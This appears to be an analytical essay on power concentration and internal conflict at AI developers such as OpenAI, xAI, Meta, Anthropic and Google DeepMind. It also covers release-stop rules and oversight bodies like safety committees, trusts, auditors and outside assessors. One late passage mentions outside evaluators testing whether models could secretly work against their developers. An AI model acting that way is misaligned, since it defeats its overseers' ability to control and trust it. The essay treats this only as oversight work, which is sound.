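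The result is that decentralisation wins, however much coordination matters, as long as λ is below 17/28. That means managers who care up to about one and a half times as much about their own division as about the other. Centralisation wins only if coordination is important *and* the managers are more partisan than this. With δ set to 1, the model's formulas give these losses, compared with those under a headquarters that knew everything:

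| Weight on own division (λ) | Extra loss if headquarters decides | Extra loss if the managers decide |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| 0.75 | 10.3% | 12.0% |
| 0.95 | 14.3% | 22.3% |

Central authority is most useful to a company whose executives already behave like rivals. Such a company could also try to make its executives less partisan. Alonso and colleagues describe how Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, set up a committee in 1923 where engineers from different divisions exchanged ideas while the divisions kept their authority.

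For years Google had two AI laboratories, Google Brain, which started inside the company, and DeepMind, a London start-up that Google bought in 2014. They had separate leaders and built separate language models. Having two laboratories was tolerable while most research projects were small, and it gave a new idea two chances. If each laboratory independently had a 60% chance of backing a good idea, there was an 84% chance that at least one would back it. But a very large model takes so many chips and people that two rival efforts become expensive, which the model represents as a rise in δ. In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, merged the laboratories under Demis Hassabis. Jeff Dean, who had led Google's AI research, became the company's chief scientist. Google announced its first Gemini models that December.

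The merger appears to be a good example of central authority ending an expensive division, but it is unclear how much credit it deserves, because the two laboratories had already started working on Gemini together and ChatGPT had given everyone at Google a reason to cooperate. A single chain of command also did not guarantee care. In February 2024, Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people after it produced historically inaccurate ones, and co-founder Sergey Brin blamed a lack of thorough testing.

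The merger also didn't create a dominant chief executive. Hassabis can settle disputes inside the laboratory, but he answers to Pichai. Google centralised authority over one area, research, and an executive team that shares power could do the same by agreeing who is in charge of it.

### Clear responsibility

When several people share a decision, each can blame the others if it fails, which a single chief executive can't do as easily. Companies without managers are an extreme case of this problem. In a large sample of video-game developers, Lee (2022) found in *The myth of the flat start‐up* that flatter companies had more creative success but were more likely to fail commercially, as staff drifted into power struggles and aimless exploration. Each extra layer of management was associated with about 14% more global sales and about 1% lower customer ratings, according to Fast Company Middle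 East's *Why it’s dangerous to have a company without hierarchy*. Successful studios can also afford more managers, so some of the 14% may be a result of success.

In an interview for Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Startups Need Hierarchical Structure*, Lee said that without managers, competition among employees for projects may get out of control. The most successful companies that start flat usually add managers when they reach 20 or 30 employees. AI developers passed that size long ago, but the fights over computing power described earlier seem very similar to the competition Lee described.

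Adding layers of managers differs from having a dominant leader, however, and may even be the opposite. In its early days, Google removed its engineering managers and had a few hundred people report to one vice-president. According to Fast Company Middle East, staff then took expense reports and minor quarrels straight to the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, and the experiment lasted only a few months. Removing managers had left more for the people at the top to handle. Lee's results therefore support giving managers authority of their own, which managers under a dominant chief executive are thought to lack.

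Groups that claim to have no leaders may also have hidden ones. *The Tyranny of Structurelessness* (Freeman, 2019), an essay from around 1970 that *Jacobin* reprinted, criticised the women's liberation movement for its faith in leaderless groups. Freeman argued that every group has a structure, and that without a formal one, an informal elite will run things. In a passage in FLOSS Manuals' *Collaborative Futures*, Freeman adds that nobody can limit an elite's power while the group denies having an elite, so the use of that power becomes "capricious". Freeman's remedy was to make the rules for decisions explicit and open to everyone.

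Freeman's argument is about political groups and rests on experience rather than systematic study, but it is a serious warning to anyone who wants to reduce a founder's power by leaving roles vague. At OpenAI, Greg Brockman's formal position below Mira Murati was a poor guide to his influence. However, explicit rules can divide authority among several people. A rule that the head of safety decides whether a model has passed its tests is as clear as one that gives the chief executive every decision. It may be clearer in practice, since a chief executive with many responsibilities can plausibly claim not to have seen the result. Accountability also requires someone who can discipline the decision-maker. A founder nobody can dismiss may face few consequences even when it is clear that they are to blame.

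### The contest for OpenAI in 2017 and 2018

OpenAI's early history is probably the best evidence that unsettled authority does harm. In 2017, its founders wanted to create a for-profit company to pay for the computers they needed. According to OpenAI, Elon Musk asked for a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the role of chief executive. In emails that became public through his lawsuit, Musk wrote that this control would quickly shrink as the board grew. Sam Altman also wanted to be chief executive.

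That September, Ilya Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk that the proposed structure could leave him with sole control of human-level AI, the kind of outcome OpenAI existed to prevent. They also told Altman that they didn't understand why the title mattered so much to him. Musk answered that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. He later suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, and he left the board in February 2018.

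The founders refused to give one person control, but they didn't settle who would make decisions. Musk had also asked Brockman and Sutskever for a list of every employee's contributions, and OpenAI then dismissed 10% to 20% of its 60 employees, according to To Vima. After Musk left, Altman and Dario Amodei agreed that employees had no faith in Brockman and Sutskever. Altman took over leadership with the conflicting promises described earlier.

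The attempts to repair this became unusually detailed. In November 2019, Altman emailed the board that Amodei would report directly to him, would get as much publicity as Brockman and Sutskever, and had agreed not to denigrate projects he didn't believe in. By March 2020, relations were so bad that Altman asked the executives to review one another in writing. Brockman accused Daniela Amodei of abusing her power, and she rebutted him point by point. At one point he offered to withdraw the review.

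A chief executive with undisputed authority could have ended much of this quickly. But the 2017 quarrel was itself about whether one person should have complete control, and people fight harder for a post the more power it carries. In a standard model of contests devised by the economist Gordon Tullock, two equal rivals each spend effort worth a quarter of the prize. If the loser gets 40% of what the winner gets, the rivals are competing only for the other 60%, and each spends effort worth 15% of the full prize.

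Central authority ends a contest for power only once that authority is secure. This fits the finding that hierarchies do more harm when ranks can change. Central authority may also end a contest by driving out the losers. If Musk had won control of OpenAI in 2017, the feuds of 2018 to 2020 might never have happened, but Sutskever and Brockman might have left, as the Amodeis later did.

### Stopping a release and launching one

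Suppose a developer plans to release a model at nine in the morning. At midnight, a tester finds that the model has given what looks like real help with a biological weapon. This could be a genuine danger or a flaw in the test, and nobody can find out which before nine. The chief executive, the head of research and the head of safety all see the result and judge it independently. Each has an 80% chance of recognising the danger if it is genuine and a 10% chance of raising a false alarm if it isn't.

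| Rule | Chance of stopping a dangerous release | Chance of delaying a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| Only the chief executive can stop it | 80% | 10% |
| All three must agree to stop it | 51% | 0.1% |
| Any one of the three can stop it | 99% | 27% |

The committee does worst at the most important task, stopping a dangerous release, because the release goes ahead when its members disagree. This result seems to support a strong chief executive, but it depends on that rule. If all three members had to agree to *launch*, any one of them could prevent it by refusing, and the committee would perform like the last row. Consensus paralysed Presidential because nothing happened without it, but doing nothing is a good default hours before a dangerous release.

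How good depends on the costs. Say that one such result in five reflects a genuine danger. Letting any of the three stop the release then beats leaving it to the chief executive if releasing a dangerous model is at least 3.6 times as bad as delaying a safe one. Two days' delay is cheap by that standard. (The chief executive may also be on a plane at midnight.)

The 99% figure may be too high. If the head of safety owes their job to the chief executive, or both trust the same mistaken report, their judgements aren't independent, and the figure falls back towards 80%. Executives could also abuse the power to order a stop, for example by holding up a colleague's product until they get more computing resources. The company could limit this by requiring a written reason and having each stop expire after, say, 48 hours unless a fresh test supports it. The chief executive must not be able to lift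 the stop before the new test is done, because that would recreate the arrangement in the first row of the table.

The power to stop a release and the power to launch one can belong to different people. Launching requires weighing customers, cash, competitors and risk against one another, and there is a good case for letting one person do that after hearing from everybody. A two-day pause requires only a good reason for doubt. Toyota's assembly workers can halt the production line by pulling a cord, but they don't decide which cars to build. A chief executive could keep the final say on strategy, budgets and release dates, and lose very little by letting several other people call a temporary halt.

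If the release fixes a flaw that attackers are already using, delaying it two days could do more damage than shipping it despite the suspicious test result, so a developer would need a different rule for urgent repairs. The power to stop also helps only when there is a specific action to stop, and there was none when OpenAI's superalignment team failed to get the chips it had asked for.

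## Whether AI developers with more concentrated power have more conflict

Developers with an unchallenged leader should have more infighting than those where several executives share power if concentrated power causes conflict, and less if secure central authority ends power struggles. Events at seven developers in 2025 and 2026 allow a rough comparison, although outsiders see only part of the conflict inside any company.

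### Signs that outsiders can observe

Departures are the easiest sign of conflict to count. Co-founder departures are the most useful because the number of founders is fixed at the start, while the total for other executives depends on who is included. 智东西's *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, counted at least 11 departures of executives and project leaders from OpenAI between April and mid-July 2026. A month later, The Verge's podcast interview *OpenAI’s executive exodus has one big winner* named only seven since April, including two who had left after the Chinese count. People also leave because of illness, wealth or boredom, so a departure is evidence of conflict only if something connects it to a dispute.

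Other possible signs of conflict are reports of coalitions, the exclusion of safety staff from decisions, leaks, and public dissent, but these are harder to interpret. Public dissent may mean that staff have a lot to object to or that they feel safe objecting. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired said in their open letter that they feared the company's communications about their dismissals had chilled open disagreement, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). If they are right, public dissent at OpenAI may fall because conflict there has got worse.

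### Founders at xAI and Anthropic

The claim that concentrated power causes conflict fits xAI better than any other developer, at least by the number of departures. Elon Musk started the company in 2023 with 11 co-founders, and all of them had reportedly left by late March 2026, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026). The last two to leave were Manuel Kroiss, who led the first and largest stage of training, and Ross Nordeen, whom *Business Insider* had described as Musk's "right-hand operator".

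OpenAI also started with 11 founders, and Fortune (2024) reported that three remained after nearly nine years. If xAI's founders had left at the same steady rate, three or four would have gone by March 2026. Anthropic's seven founders still shared control when the company went public in November 2026, and none appears to have left. At OpenAI's rate, about four would have. Power is most concentrated at xAI and least at Anthropic, so the three companies fall in the order that the causal claim predicts, though they would do so by chance one time in six.

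Musk gave his own explanation. In February 2026, after two co-founders left, he reorganised xAI into four areas and told staff that "what matters is velocity and acceleration", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026). The next month he wrote that the company "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it, as Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) reported. The two founders who left in February spoke warmly of their time there, and one thanked Musk by name, according to eWeek's *Six xAI Co-Founders Exit Amid Grok Controversy, SpaceX Merger*. (Anyone holding shares in a company that SpaceX has just bought has reason to be polite about its owner.)

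These departures don't show that xAI had factions. The vice-presidents at the microcomputer firms responded to a dominant leader by forming alliances, but an AI researcher with other offers can leave instead, and no coalition among xAI's founders is publicly known. There is equally little evidence about safety disputes. Anonymous former employees complained in February 2026 that xAI neglected safety work, and Musk replied that safety was everyone's job rather than a separate department's. A company with hardly any safety staff would have hardly anyone to exclude from decisions, so it could appear to have little conflict by that measure.

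Anthropic has more public dissent than its stable group of founders would suggest. In his resignation letter, Mrinank Sharma wrote that people there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", as quoted in Mint's *Anthropic's AI safety head Mrinank Sharma quits, shares cryptic post*. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation drew more attention, had joined Anthropic partly for its reputation for safety, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. Neither blamed Dario Amodei's power. Tom Blomfield, a co-founder of the British bank Monzo, took a job on Anthropic's computing supply in July and had left by late November, according to Tech.eu's *Tom Blomfield has left Anthropic after less than six months* (2026). This single departure is very weak evidence of conflict because its cause is unknown.

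At Anthropic, shared power may also be a result of harmony. The company's founders had already chosen to leave OpenAI together. People who trust one another this much are more willing to share control, and they would probably quarrel less however power was divided.

### Meta before and after 2025

Comparing Meta before and after Mark Zuckerberg took closer control of AI research in 2025 avoids some of these problems. That June, Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, which labels training data, and hired its 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, according to Fortune (2025). Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, began reporting to Wang. In November, LeCun announced he was leaving to start his own company.

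LeCun criticised Zuckerberg and Wang in an interview with the *Financial Times*. According to Small (2026), in *Ex-Meta AI Chief Slams New Boss as ‘Young’ and ‘Inexperienced’*, he said that Zuckerberg "basically sidelined the entire GenAI organization", the group behind Meta's Llama models, after Llama 4 flopped and critics accused the team of fudging its test results. He also expected more people to leave. His view of Wang was more mixed than the headlines suggested. Ngo (2026), in *AI godfather Yann LeCun calls Meta billionaire AI chief Alexandr Wang ‘inexperienced’*, quotes him as saying that Wang had no research experience but "learns fast" and "knows what he doesn't know".

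Reporters disagreed about why LeCun left. Landymore's *Mark Zuckerberg's Former Top AI Scientist Reveals Exactly Why He Quit* attributed his departure mainly to his relations with Zuckerberg and Wang. Semafor's *AI 'godfather' LeCun slights Meta's superintelligence chief Wang* (2026) emphasised a technical disagreement, since LeCun doesn't believe that ever larger language models will lead to superintelligence. Both articles rely on LeCun's account in the same interview, and his new company would benefit if he is right about language models.

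The technical explanation is incomplete, because LeCun had held that opinion since the early days of ChatGPT and still stayed at Meta for about three years. He left after Zuckerberg had settled the question without him, which fits Eisenhardt and Bourgeois's proposition that disagreement turns into something worse when power is centralised. But the failure of Llama 4 could have caused both the takeover and the bad feeling. A committee of executives would probably have reorganised the team too, and the people it demoted would have resented that.

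The new division also lost at least eight important employees within two months of its launch, according to eWeek's *AI Godfather Slams Meta's $300M Bet on 29-Year-Old Boss*. The article mentions reports that Meta had offered people at OpenAI signing bonuses of $100 million. Staff who join for that much money may leave for more, and some may have disliked the job, so the eight exits are weak evidence about Zuckerberg's leadership.

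### Google DeepMind's exits and its change of leader

Many of the departures from Google DeepMind came before Google tightened central control. David Silver left in February 2026, and Noam Shazeer, a leader of the Gemini models, went to OpenAI in June, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind loses both its CEO and chief scientist*. John Jumper, who shared the Nobel prize with Demis Hassabis, went to Anthropic. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that the next flagship model was also months late.

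On August 5, Google announced that Hassabis would step down as the laboratory's chief executive to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and Gemini, without the title of chief executive, and reports to Sundar Pichai. Google said the same day that its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, was leaving to found a company with three colleagues.

Google presented all this as amicable. In a message to staff, reprinted in The Free Press Journal's *With These Changes We're Going To Keep Driving Our Momentum*, Pichai wrote that he and Hassabis had long discussed a role that would let Hassabis concentrate on the future of AI. Alphabet also invested in Dean's company, which would be odd after a bitter fight. According to Nolan, Dean told the *New York Times* that a team outside a public company has room to make decisions that aren't purely in its financial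 interest. Dean may have disagreed with Google about aims, but his remark is hardly evidence of a faction.

By the autumn, Pichai had more direct control of Google DeepMind's models and many researchers had left. But Silver, Shazeer and Jumper left before that change, while Pichai, Hassabis and Dean all had considerable authority, so it can't have caused their departures. A company can therefore lose many senior people without having a single dominant executive.

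### Two start-ups that lost founders

Thinking Machines Lab had conflict among its leaders. One co-founder, Andrew Tulloch, left for Meta in October 2025, according to eWeek's *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab Loses Key Leaders*. In January 2026, Mira Murati told staff that she had fired another, the chief technology officer Barret Zoph. *Thinking Machines Exodus Tests Investor Appetite for a $50 Billion Valuation*, by Woo and Palazzolo, cites a source who said her stated reasons were poor performance and talking to competitors. The publication Core Memory reported that she had cited "unethical conduct".

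OpenAI gave a different account. *Fortune* (2026) reported that Fidji Simo, who then ran OpenAI's products, said the company had spent several weeks arranging to hire Zoph. In a memo seen by Bloomberg, Simo wrote that Zoph had told Murati on Monday that he was considering leaving, and that she fired him on Wednesday. OpenAI hired him along with Luke Metz, also a co-founder, and Sam Schoenholz, an early team member. Neither Zoph nor either company commented on the record to *Fortune*.

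If Simo's account is right, Zoph negotiated with a competitor for weeks before he told Murati. That counts as withholding in the sense used here, but most people looking for a new job do the same, even if they have mild bosses. Three colleagues leaving together also looks like a coalition, but all three had worked at OpenAI before, so old ties may explain their choice better than Murati's reported control of the board. The other two left even though she had the authority to dismiss Zoph, which counts somewhat against the rival claim that a clear chain of command prevents conflict.

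Safe Superintelligence shows no public sign of internal conflict. Its chief executive, Daniel Gross, left at the end of June 2025. Reuters' *Sutskever to lead Safe Superintelligence after Meta poaches CEO Gross* (2025) cites sources who said Gross would lead Meta's AI products division. Ilya Sutskever wrote that Gross's time at the company had been "winding down", The American Bazaar reported. Gross said publicly that he expected miracles from the company, and Meta acquired a stake in his investment business, according to Calcalist's *I expect miracles*.

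After Gross left Safe Superintelligence, Sutskever became chief executive and said that the technical team would "continue" to report to him, so he already had authority over research while Gross held the higher post. Gross's departure made power at the company more concentrated, and Meta's money is enough to explain why he left.

### Brockman's rise at OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI had the most eventful year. In March 2026, *The Information*'s organisation chart described Greg Brockman as reporting to Sam Altman and spending most of his time writing code. By August, *The Verge*'s Hayden Field was describing him as the person who ran the company day to day.

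Brockman gained most of this authority as other people gave it up. When Simo went on medical leave, he stood in for her on products. In May he formally took charge of product strategy, in addition to data centre construction, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI looks to bring ChatGPT, Codex under one product team*. The Decoder's *Greg Brockman consolidates OpenAI's product teams to build an "agentic future"* reported OpenAI's statement at the time that Simo had helped plan the change and would return. She left in July instead, and Brockman took over the ChatGPT business, according to PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure* (2026). In August the revenue chief, Denise Dresser, and the former chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, left within days of each other. In September, Brockman was the public face of Astra's launch, according to Stratechery's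 *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*.

Field doubts that Brockman had a master plan, and the order of events mostly supports her. Three heads of OpenAI's projects in video, science and business software had left by the time he took his formal role in May. Some exits, such as the marketing chief's, added little to his power. Dresser's exit, however, came after he had gained power. According to The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety*, he telephoned her in August, eight months after she had started, to tell her that her time at OpenAI was coming to an end. But a new operational leader who replaces a sales executive hasn't necessarily fought with her.

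OpenAI says nothing unusual happened. According to Mint's *OpenAI leadership exits*, Brockman told CNBC that the press scrutinises departures from OpenAI more closely than those elsewhere, and that different periods need different leaders. Simo said that a chronic illness had worsened severely. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) attributed the changes mainly to strategy, as the company prepared for a stock-market listing and tried to catch up with Anthropic in sales to businesses. Field's sources agreed that companies often change executives before a listing, but found it unusual for so many to leave so quickly.

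The 2026 exits also look less exceptional beside those of 2024. Co-founder John Schulman left OpenAI that August, and Fortune (2024) reported speculation on social media that Altman was driving staff away. Brockman began a long sabbatical at the same time, so OpenAI was already losing senior people when he had no operational role.

It is unclear whether Brockman's rise made power more concentrated. Altman has fewer strong executives around him than he had in March, but Brockman is now much stronger. In Eisenhardt and Bourgeois's study, politics was associated with a wide power gap between the chief executive and the next most powerful person. At OpenAI that gap has probably narrowed, while the executives below Brockman face a wider one. The theory could therefore predict less politics between Brockman and Altman and more among everyone else, but no published evidence distinguishes between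 these effects.

Altman's dispute with his finance chief, Sarah Friar, is a clearer case of conflict. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*, a Reuters report from June 2026, cites three people who said the two had clashed over whether OpenAI could be ready to go public so soon. Altman reportedly told her to find a way or hire bankers and lawyers who could. Another person said Friar later told advisers that the company's leaders agreed on the timing. Altman said on television that he didn't want to rush.

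So far this is an open disagreement that the chief executive won. But 智东西 reported in July that Friar had lost influence over important financial decisions and that OpenAI had left her out of some key meetings. If accurate, this is the most direct sign in this period of executives withholding information from each other at any of the seven developers. Missing those meetings would also have made it harder for Friar to challenge plans. These claims come from a single report, though, and Friar's later assurance may mean that she had changed her mind, or only that a finance chief shouldn't reveal a split to the advisers on a listing.

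### The seven developers side by side

The judgements about power in this table are approximate and based on both legal control and what is known about who makes decisions. People who give more weight to voting power would rank Zuckerberg level with Musk.

| Developer | Who holds power | Departures | Other signs of conflict or withholding | Main alternative explanation | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
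| xAI | Musk, overwhelmingly | All 11 co-founders, by March 2026 | Anonymous complaints about safety work, February 2026 | Reorganisation and the merger with SpaceX | The Next Web; Bloomberg |
| Meta | Zuckerberg, over research too since 2025 | LeCun, November 2025; at least eight early exits from the new division | LeCun's public criticism, January 2026 | Failure of Llama 4; dispute over methods | Small; Semafor; eWeek |
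| Thinking Machines | Murati, reportedly | Three co-founders, October 2025 to January 2026 | Conflicting accounts of a dismissal | Offers from Meta and OpenAI | Fortune; eWeek |
| OpenAI | Altman, with Brockman increasingly strong | At least 11 senior people, April to July 2026; two more in August | Clash with Friar; dismissal of three safety researchers | Illness, strategy and a planned listing | 智东西; Daily Sabah; Mint; ABC News |
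| Safe Superintelligence | Sutskever, more clearly since June 2025 | One co-founder, June 2025 | None public | An offer from Meta | Reuters; Calcalist |
| Google DeepMind | Pichai, more directly since August 2026 | Silver, Shazeer, Jumper and Dean, February to August 2026 | Dean's remark about public companies | Late models; offers from competitors | Nolan; The Decoder |
| Anthropic | Seven co-founders jointly | No known co-founder; Sharma, Coxon and Blomfield in 2026 | Public warnings about safety | Founders who had already chosen one another | Mint; Indulgexpress; Tech.eu |

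The top and bottom rows favour the claim that concentrated power causes conflict, but the rows between them show no clear pattern. Safe Superintelligence has a strong leader and no visible conflict, while Google DeepMind lost several famous researchers under a parent company whose authority was spread over several people.

### Why the pattern doesn't establish a cause

A study of seven companies can reliably detect only a very large correlation between concentrated power and conflict. The correlation in the sample has to exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant by the usual test. If the true correlation were 0.5, which would be large for this kind of research, the study would miss it about four times out of five.

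The seven cases are also not independent. Gross and Tulloch went to Meta, Shazeer and Zoph to OpenAI, and Jumper to Anthropic. According to 智东西, three people who ran Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, also went to Meta. Each move counts as a sign of trouble at the company that lost someone, even when the person left because of money another company offered. Zuckerberg may have been able to bid so quickly because hardly anyone at Meta could stop him. If so, concentrated power at Meta led to departures at other developers.

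Company size and growth also distort the count of senior departures. OpenAI had roughly 4,500 employees in March 2026, and Anthropic had around 2,000 in February. If the number of senior staff is proportional to company size and they leave at the same rate, OpenAI would have more than twice as many senior departures even if the two companies were led the same way. Fast growth also changes jobs, and someone who was good at running a small research group may not want to run a department of hundreds.

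Brockman has a point about press coverage. Reporters follow OpenAI's executives closely, and Musk's lawsuit made years of the company's private messages public, while no court case has done the same to Safe Superintelligence or Google DeepMind. This difference probably makes OpenAI look worse relative to the others than it is, but it can't explain why all of xAI's founders left.

Staff also choose whom to work for. People who joined xAI in 2023 knew what Musk was like as a boss, so they were presumably more willing than most researchers to put up with a dominant leader. That makes their departures more striking. At Anthropic, this self-selection could increase public dissent, because the company attracts people such as Coxon who care a great deal about safety and will object when they think the company falls short on it.

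### Results that would count against the claim

A fair test would rate each leader's power by how often they win disagreements, before examining departures. Researchers would then ask current and former staff in confidence whether colleagues lobby in private or keep information from one another, and repeat the questions every six months. The causal claim would be less plausible if infighting were just as common at developers where several executives regularly win arguments, or if it didn't rise after one person took over decisions that others used to make.

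More limited evidence may arrive sooner. If Anthropic's founders start to leave while the rest still share power, the contrast between Anthropic and xAI will weaken. If Zuckerberg hands control of research back to its managers and the resentment continues, his dominance probably wasn't what sustained it. If OpenAI stops losing executives after it lists its shares, while Brockman still controls as much as he does now, the listing will look like a better explanation for the 2026 departures than his power.

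## What limits a dominant chief executive: boards, auditors, whistleblowers and staff

A dominant chief executive can do less damage if someone else can learn of a bad decision in time and stop it. Those two abilities often belong to different people. A safety researcher may know that a test went wrong but have no power to delay anything, while a director who could order a delay may hear about the test only from the chief executive.

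The last column of this table includes only publicly known cases. A check can also work without the public knowing, when a leader drops a plan because they expect someone to block it.

| Check | Who can use it | What they can learn without the chief executive | What they can stop | Known use against a leader's wishes at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Directors of the OpenAI Foundation | What outside experts and individual staff tell them | A model's release | None |
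| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Five trustees | Notice of some major corporate changes | Nothing directly, but they can replace most directors | None |
| Internal audit | Company auditors who report to the board | Company records, interviews | Nothing directly | None |
| Outside assessment | Organisations the developer hires | Models, records and staff, within an agreed scope | Nothing directly, but they can publish | None |
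| Whistleblower law | Mainly safety staff | What they see at work | Nothing directly, but authorities may act | None |
| Staff pressure | Employees the company needs | What they see at work and in public records | Whatever depends on their work or goodwill | Greg Brockman's political donations, 2026 |

### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI's committee has the strongest formal power of the six, and it became independent of management in stages. In May 2024, Altman was one of the four directors who led it, and it could only make recommendations to the full board, according to OpenAI (2024). Later that year, the company reorganised the committee without Altman, under Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University. It could now delay a release until the company had dealt with its concerns, Peters reported. The attorneys general of California and Delaware made this oversight a condition of OpenAI's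 restructuring in October 2025. Kolter also gained the right to observe how the operating company's board decides on safety, according to AllMind. Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee's concerns range from help with weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that harm people's mental health (Fortune, 2025).

The committee's main weakness is that it depends on management for information. Under the 2024 terms, the company's leaders brief it on safety tests before major releases. A chief executive who wanted to release a model could describe the results favourably, and four part-time directors might not know what to ask. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its internal advisory group "may" review decisions about risk. If managers choose which decisions the group sees, they also influence what reaches the committee. Murati testified about the same kind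 of choice, saying Altman had misinformed her about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review.

In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Christiano once led research at OpenAI on making language models behave as intended, and later founded the organisation that METR grew out of. He is more likely than most directors to notice what a briefing leaves out, and he knows people who could tell him. In the friendly-boards model, a chief executive has less reason to withhold information from a board that has its own sources. Christiano can observe the operating company's board meetings but can't vote in them.

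Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever stopped anything, citing confidentiality. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, its head of safety systems explained the decision, and CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* doesn't mention the committee. Managers may have acted alone, or they may have expected the committee to refuse. A delay to a model that Altman had publicly promised for a certain date would be a clearer sign of the committee's power.

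Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in autumn 2026, wrote to the committee directly. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they asked the company to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. They also said colleagues were repeating an allegation about a board-level memo, though the company had never put that allegation to the three of them. The letter reached the directors without management's help, but by then the researchers had lost access to the models and records that would have made them most useful as informants.

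The committee's powers might not last, either. A scholar told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to change the 2025 agreement if the company's structure got in the way of a stock-market listing. The scholar added that Altman "seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants".

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's trust works more slowly because its trustees can act only through the directors they elect, who could give Dario Amodei instructions or replace him. The trustees would have to notice a problem, agree about it, find new directors and wait for the new board to act. This might be quick enough for a dispute about the company's direction over several years, but not for one about a model due for release within days.

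The trustees have some information of their own. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, they have backgrounds in fields such as AI safety and national security, and Anthropic must notify them of certain actions that could significantly alter the company. When it announced a new trustee, Anthropic said that the trustees also advise the board and the company's leaders, so they have regular contact with both. None of this guarantees that they hear about a failed safety test.

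The board has its own safety and risk committee. KSL reports that its members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. Narasimhan knows how a company tests a product that could kill people, but neither man is an AI researcher, so they rely on Anthropic's staff to interpret results. Mowshowitz regards the trust itself as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

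Shareholders can also take the trust's powers away. Its lawyers explained in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that, as a safeguard for investors, a supermajority of stockholders could change it without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objects mainly to this provision. The objection is serious because investors would be most tempted to use the provision when the trust was costing them money.

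Anthropic's listing seems to have shifted this danger from investors to the founders. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes. If the founders can now overrule the trust with employees' help, as Mowshowitz thinks, Amodei would need the support of at least three other founders and many employees. The trust is therefore a better safeguard against one founder at odds with the rest than against seven founders who agree.

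### Internal auditors who report to the board

Directors would depend less on the chief executive if they had investigators inside the company. The governance researcher Jonas Schuett proposed this in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), borrowing an arrangement common at banks and other large companies. Managers run the work, risk and compliance staff monitor it, and an internal audit team checks whether both are doing their jobs. The audit team reports to the board rather than to senior management. Schuett suggested that it could also be a contact point for whistleblowers.

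An internal audit team at OpenAI could go through the records of every serious alert and tell the directors how often staff had missed the company's 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm. The team couldn't stop a training run, so the board would still have to act on the findings.

The best-known success comes from outside AI. In 2002, Cynthia Cooper, who ran internal audit at the telephone company WorldCom, grew suspicious of its accounts. Her team worked partly at night to avoid attention. When the finance chief, Scott Sullivan, asked her to postpone the inquiry, she went to the head of the board's audit committee instead. The company had recorded $3.8 billion of ordinary expenses as investments, and the board fired Sullivan. Cooper's department answered to Sullivan on most matters, so without her access to a director, the inquiry might easily have ended with his request.

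Schuett warned that senior managers can capture an audit team, that audits slow work down, and that auditors may fail to recognise a bad practice. The danger of capture is smaller if the board alone decides whom to appoint as chief auditor, what to pay them and whether to dismiss them. The third problem is harder at an AI developer, where the people best able to judge a safety test are often the ones who designed it. (Stock-market rules don't guarantee an audit team. The New York Stock Exchange requires one, but Nasdaq, where Anthropic listed, does not.)

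### Assessors chosen by the developer

The US government has pushed developers towards internal and external checks. On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Under it, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to the Reuters report *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before those standards are set.

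OpenAI says it is already meeting its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements on November 16 with the outside organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will put six people inside the company for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.

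This access is substantial, but less than Altman promised on September 12, when he said outside evaluators would have access like an employee's. The assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and the company limits whom they can talk to. METR proposed a broad survey of models' misbehaviour but got access to one large training run. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A director worried about a dominant chief executive would most want to know whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, and none of the four assessors will check that.

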